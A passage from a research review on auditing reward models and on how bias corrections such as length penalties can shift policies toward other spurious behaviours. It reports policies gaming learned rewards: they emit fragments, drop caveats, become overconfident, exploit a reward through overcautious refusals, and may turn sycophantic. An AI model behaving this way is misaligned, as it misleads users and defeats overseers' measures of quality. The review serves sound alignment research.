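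Automatic descriptions do not always identify what a feature detects. One description referred to data structures and programming functions, but the feature responded to the asterisks and underscores used for emphasis. Reusing features across reward models is also risky. Features selected on a Skywork model raised the Tulu 3 reward model's accuracy on hard items from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

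The method can also be applied to traits other than formatting, such as politeness. Adding polite phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy on 200 mathematics and coding items from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off features linked to politeness raised it to 66.0%.

### Tracing a weight to training pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimates which training pairs gave a behaviour its weight, which the methods above do not show. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how much a result would change if one training pair counted for slightly more.

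Retraining the reward model once for every pair would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues instead generate many slightly altered versions of the trained model, all of which still fit the training data well. For each version, they record the loss on every training pair and the loss on a set of test items. The susceptibility of the test result to a pair is

−Cov(test loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

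Suppose one altered version has a loss on a particular pair that is 0.2 lower than usual, and a loss of 0.9 on hard items. Another has a loss on the pair that is 0.2 higher than usual, and a loss of 0.7 on hard items. The covariance between the two losses is −0.02, so the susceptibility, which is its negative, is +0.02. Versions that fit this pair better do worse on hard items, which suggests that giving the pair more influence would make the reward model worse at them.

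Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs in the Skywork data, using a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They wanted to raise loss on RM-Bench's easy items and lower it on normal and hard ones, so they solved for the smallest change in the pairs' influence that should produce this result. About 5% of pairs received negative influence, which they implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

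A reward model retrained on the reweighted data got 56.6% of hard items right, up from 42.4%. Its accuracy on easy items fell by almost as much, from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 percentage points.

The repair also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy versions of RM-Bench requests that sound unsafe but should be answered. The researchers suspected that this drop involved pairs in which a full answer had beaten a much shorter refusal, because reducing the reward for length would tend to reduce the influence of such pairs. They found 2,112 of them, with an average influence of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

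To test the explanation, they restored those pairs to normal influence and retrained. The drop on these requests shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on hard items remained. Few audits trace an unwanted behaviour to particular training pairs and then confirm most of the link with an experiment.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for different subjects and for the two kinds of safety request, avoided the collapse without this correction. It raised accuracy on hard items by 10.2 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The original weights also improved accuracy on hard items by 16.0 and 13.6 points on other sizes of Gemma 2, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

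The calculation also exposed a fault in the data. In more than 2,500 pairs, the two answers had identical susceptibilities because the software had cut off the text before either answer began.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is one obstacle. A more basic problem is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the repair and to measure its success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The theory also covers only small changes in influence, while the changes here were large. The retraining experiments are therefore better evidence than the susceptibilities.

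### Inferring the reward from a policy's answers

An outside auditor may have no access to the reward model. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers what a policy was trained to do by comparing its answers with those of the base policy. Many rewards could explain the same change in behaviour, so the method returns a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single estimate.

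The method uses a fixed language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ · φ. It starts by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero. It then treats the trained policy's answer to each prompt as preferred to the base policy's, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to update the probabilities of different weights. A weight remains uncertain when the answers don't provide enough evidence to estimate it precisely.

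To check the results, Bou and colleagues trained small language models with a known reward, a classifier that penalises toxic text. The inferred reward scored the trained policy's answer higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With a helpfulness reward, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both sizes.

The distribution narrowed with each of the five rounds of data. A new policy trained on the estimate from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the estimates from later rounds wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the real classifier.

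Uncertainty in the inferred reward can also help detect altered prompts. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the inferred reward was more uncertain for the resulting answers. Given one answer to an altered prompt and one to an unaltered prompt, this uncertainty identified the answer to the altered prompt 86–88% of the time. The toxicity classifier's own score did so only 55–58% of the time, little better than guessing.

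The distribution over weights can narrow without becoming more accurate. In a comparison of one round with five, the distribution was much narrower with five, but accuracy on pairs was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, so any extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation, which treats the weights as independent of one another.

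The inferred weights apply to a language model's internal numbers, not to named behaviours, so interpreting them takes a further step. They also describe how the policy changed, so the method could make the reward appear to favour length when longer answers were only a side effect of rewarding accuracy.

### One audit from start to finish: hedging

Hedging is a good test case because it can help or annoy a user depending on whether the answer is right. The example audit below uses invented numbers.

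The auditor defines hedging as wording that signals the answer may be wrong, such as "I think" or "I'm not certain", without changing the answer. Refusals and numerical probabilities don't count, because a reward model may treat them differently. The audit distribution consists of 400 factual questions, each with one answer from the base policy. Of these answers, 300 are right and 100 are wrong, and the auditor keeps the two groups separate throughout.

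A language model rewrites each answer twice, as in RATE, to produce a hedged version and a plain one. A person checks that both make the same factual claim. The auditor also paraphrases each answer without changing its degree of certainty.

The reward model then scores all the versions. To set a unit, the auditor has the base policy answer each question several times. Scores for the same question have a standard deviation of 2 points. Hedging lowers the score by an average of 0.9 points for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, or 0.45 ± 0.05 and 0.40 ± 0.08 standard deviations (95% margins of error), so the difference between the groups could be chance. Neutral paraphrases change the average score by only 0.02 standard deviations, so rewording doesn't explain the drop.

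Next, labellers choose between the hedged and plain versions of the same answers, without being told which answers are right. They pick the hedged version 42% of the time for right answers and 44% for wrong ones. For comparison, the auditor converts the reward model's score gap for each pair into a Bradley–Terry probability that the hedged version is preferred. These probabilities average 31% for right answers and 33% for wrong ones.

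To measure outcomes, the auditor randomly gives other participants either the hedged or the plain version and asks them to submit a final answer. They gain 1 point if it is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. They can look up the correct answer first, but lose 0.2 points for doing so. Hedging raises the share who look it up from 20% to 60%.

When the original answer is right, the extra checking is wasted and loses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points per person. When the answer is wrong, each check turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 0.8, so hedging gains 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 points.

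| Effect of hedging | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score change, in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Share preferring the hedged version, as predicted by the reward model | 31% | 33% |
| Share of labellers preferring the hedged version | 42% | 44% |
| Change in users' points | −0.08 | +0.72 |

The reward model penalises hedging more than labellers do. That gap could come from the original training data, the fitting or the underlying language model, and training on more pairs like these might close it. But even a reward model that matched the labellers perfectly would penalise hedging on wrong answers, where hedging helps users most. Correcting that would require different labels, for example from people who know the right answer or have seen what happened to the user.

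Giving hedging a positive weight everywhere would be a crude repair. With a quarter of answers wrong, hedging all of them gains users 0.75 × (−0.08) + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.12 points on average, while hedging only the wrong ones gains 0.18. The right weight also changes as the policy improves. If later training reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, hedging every answer would leave users 0.04 points worse off on average, so the auditor would have to repeat the outcome test on the new policy's answers.

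## What an audit can and cannot certify

In the hedging example, the right weight changed as the policy's answers changed. The same problem affects corrections to a reward model. Suppose an audit finds too much weight on length, and the developers subtract just enough from the scores of longer answers to bring that weight to zero. A repeat audit will show zero, because the developers calculated the correction on the same answers. But the policy then trains on its own answers, and training still favours whatever else raises the score.

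A correction can reduce the targeted behaviour without improving the answers, while training shifts another unwanted behaviour that is correlated with the first. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution".

### An experiment with length penalties

To test for substitution, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

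They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
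| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. But at λ = 8, the policies answered fewer trivia questions correctly and stated higher confidence in their answers. Their confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a right answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

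The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the extra 19 points and higher confidence for 4, so the policies became more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the shift by noting that reward models tend to score confident wording highly and that hedging takes words, so a length penalty gives the policy another reason to drop its caveats. This explains the higher confidence more directly than the lost accuracy, and they did not test whether the reward model's weight on confidence caused the shift. They also used fixed penalties instead of measuring the weight on length and cancelling it exactly, so λ = 8 may have made that weight negative.

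The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) that used the same kind of penalty with a different reward model. In that experiment, quality still declined late in training, and the policy exploited the reward through overcautious refusals. How a policy exploits the reward under this penalty may therefore depend on the models involved.

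### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average level of any spurious behaviour other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other spurious behaviour shifts | Another spurious behaviour shifts |
|---|---|---|
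| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the gain from the correction outweighs the harm from the new shift. Overcorrection can mean that the penalty was too strong, or that the targeted behaviour carried useful information. The researchers classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, treating trivia accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as the spurious behaviour. The same classification can also cover corrections made through the data, such as training on ties.

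### Why audit scores cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited answer.

This example adapts their proof. A learned reward equals accuracy plus confidence plus length, each measured in standard deviations, but only accuracy makes an answer better. In the audit set, the three behaviours are uncorrelated, so each has a weight of 1. The correction subtracts length and leaves accuracy plus confidence.

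Developers then use this corrected reward with five different base policies. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two behaviours in their own answers. If the behaviours follow a normal distribution, training on a linear reward shifts each behaviour's average by β times its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −β times the correlation between length and confidence, and changes average accuracy in the same way. At β = 1, the results are:

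| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Every row has the same audit set, with the same scores before and after the correction, and the same true quality and behaviours for each audited answer. Any calculation based only on these inputs must give the same result for all five policies. Adding more test categories or behaviours to the audit doesn't help, because the missing information is about the base policy. Checking the length of the trained policy's answers isn't enough either, because the correction shortens them by one standard deviation in all five cases.

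Measuring the accuracy and confidence of the trained policies' answers does distinguish the rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such measurements are sufficient in general, though this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The second theorem is useful in practice because it identifies what developers need to measure.

The impossibility result also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the base policy. If they do, and the auditor knows β, the auditor can weight each answer by exp(β · r) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This works poorly when training favours very rare answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 scores 10 points more than all the others. At β = 1, it would make up 69% of the trained policy's answers, but a sample of 1,000 answers from the base policy would miss it 90% of the time.

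Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the spread of the scores, which affect how strongly training changes the policy. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.73 to 1.41.

### Two corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve relating score to length and subtracts it from the score. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, before and after correction.

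Across all answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. It also gives the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the answers picked after correction to those picked before.

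| Reward model | Original correlation | After curve | Win rate | After direction removed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

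The curve made selection significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. Removing the direction improved selection for four models and worsened it for one. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the curve lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Even the within-prompt correlation predicted the outcome poorly. The smallest Skywork model's picks improved, although the curve left it with the strongest bias against length. Removing the direction brought the Allen Institute model's correlation almost to zero, but its picks got worse.

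Most of these changes are small. The researchers did not tune the curve for each reward model. They also did not measure other behaviours in the selected answers, so they cannot say whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection. Three of them, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the competing method.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to certify a success:

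- Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from the tests on five reward models.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other behaviours to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

One of the five failures involved a length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to DPO. In one setting, the penalty lowered the win rate of the policy's summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

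The survey shows a gap in reporting, and many of the 25 other corrections may have worked. But none of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, so none of them would have detected a shift like the one in the length-penalty experiment.

### What the classification assumes

The classification uses a list of behaviours and can detect substitution only onto those. Correlations in existing answers can suggest which behaviours to list. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in their own experiment.

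Someone must also decide which behaviours on the list are spurious. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so length may count as relevant to quality under the formal definition, in which case a shift towards it would not be substitution. Confidence is also debatable, because a confident tone helps users when the answer is right. The definition also covers shifts in either direction. In the original proof, the second spurious behaviour becomes less common in the cases labelled contaminated success and substitution, a change developers might welcome.

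The measure of true quality matters just as much. If multiple-choice accuracy had been the only measure, the λ = 8 penalty would have appeared harmless. Averages can also hide changes, since a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones could have the same average confidence as before.

The choice of audit set can change the correction. In one simulation, the score depended on both a behaviour and its square. The behaviour's measured weight was 1.0 on one audit set and −1.4 on another where its average level was lower. With the same base policy, the correction based on the first set led to harmful substitution, and the correction based on the second led to contaminated success.

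### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

The theorem shows that audit scores can't guarantee an outcome, but they may still predict it well. Running a benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy, and it can identify reward models that make basic errors. Benchmarks have also improved. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, includes questions with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score right answers above wrong ones by a wider margin than the differences among the right answers. Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N selection and give a useful signal for reinforcement learning.

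The most systematic evidence Lamparth and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicts policy performance comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The added noise probably made these reward models easier to tell apart than leading models are.

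Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, though the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares several ways of calculating ranking accuracy. Versions that account for how harmful an error is better predict how much the policy improves, but the correlation stays below 0.4 and is negative in some settings.

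Some reward model benchmarks predict the quality of the trained policy much better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting model. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores predict policy quality better than those of other benchmarks. Benchmarks may predict best when they resemble the tasks used to test the policy, but in both studies the benchmark's own developers produced the evidence.

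A generative reward model's reasoning may matter as well as its choices. *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on labels alone was only weakly related to the quality of the trained policy. A score that also checked the reward model's reasoning correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests than models that gave only a verdict, but they usually produced worse policies when used for training. Some partly trained reward models also produced better policies than the finished versions. This study used another learned model as the standard of quality, so that model's biases may have affected the comparison.

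Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another, because the spread of its scores depends on which answers the language model tends to give. A single leaderboard therefore cannot show which reward model is best for every language model. Even a benchmark that predicted quality perfectly would not distinguish success from contaminated success, because quality rises in both.

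### What developers would need to report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend checks for anyone who claims to have corrected a bias. Together, they amount to the following:

- State which behaviours the audit covers, which of them count as spurious, and which answers the audit used.
- Optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, using at least two base policies from different model families. With four seeds each, this takes 16 training runs.
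- Report the change in true quality and in every listed spurious behaviour, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The measure of quality should not share the reward model's criteria.
- Report the weight within prompts as well as across the whole audit set, and the spread of scores before and after the correction.
- If quality does not improve, repeat the test with only part of the correction. An improvement at some intermediate strength suggests that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the behaviour probably carried useful information.
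- Calculate the correction again on a second audit set, for example one labelled by people instead of a language model, and check whether the outcome changes.

Lamparth and colleagues accept best-of-N selection as a lower-compute substitute for training, but it can miss failures. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly under best-of-N, yet two of them quickly led to worse answers in reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to train a policy on the corrected reward should therefore include at least a short training run in the audit.

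These checks together can show at most that the correction improved quality for the tested policies without shifting any other spurious behaviour on the list.
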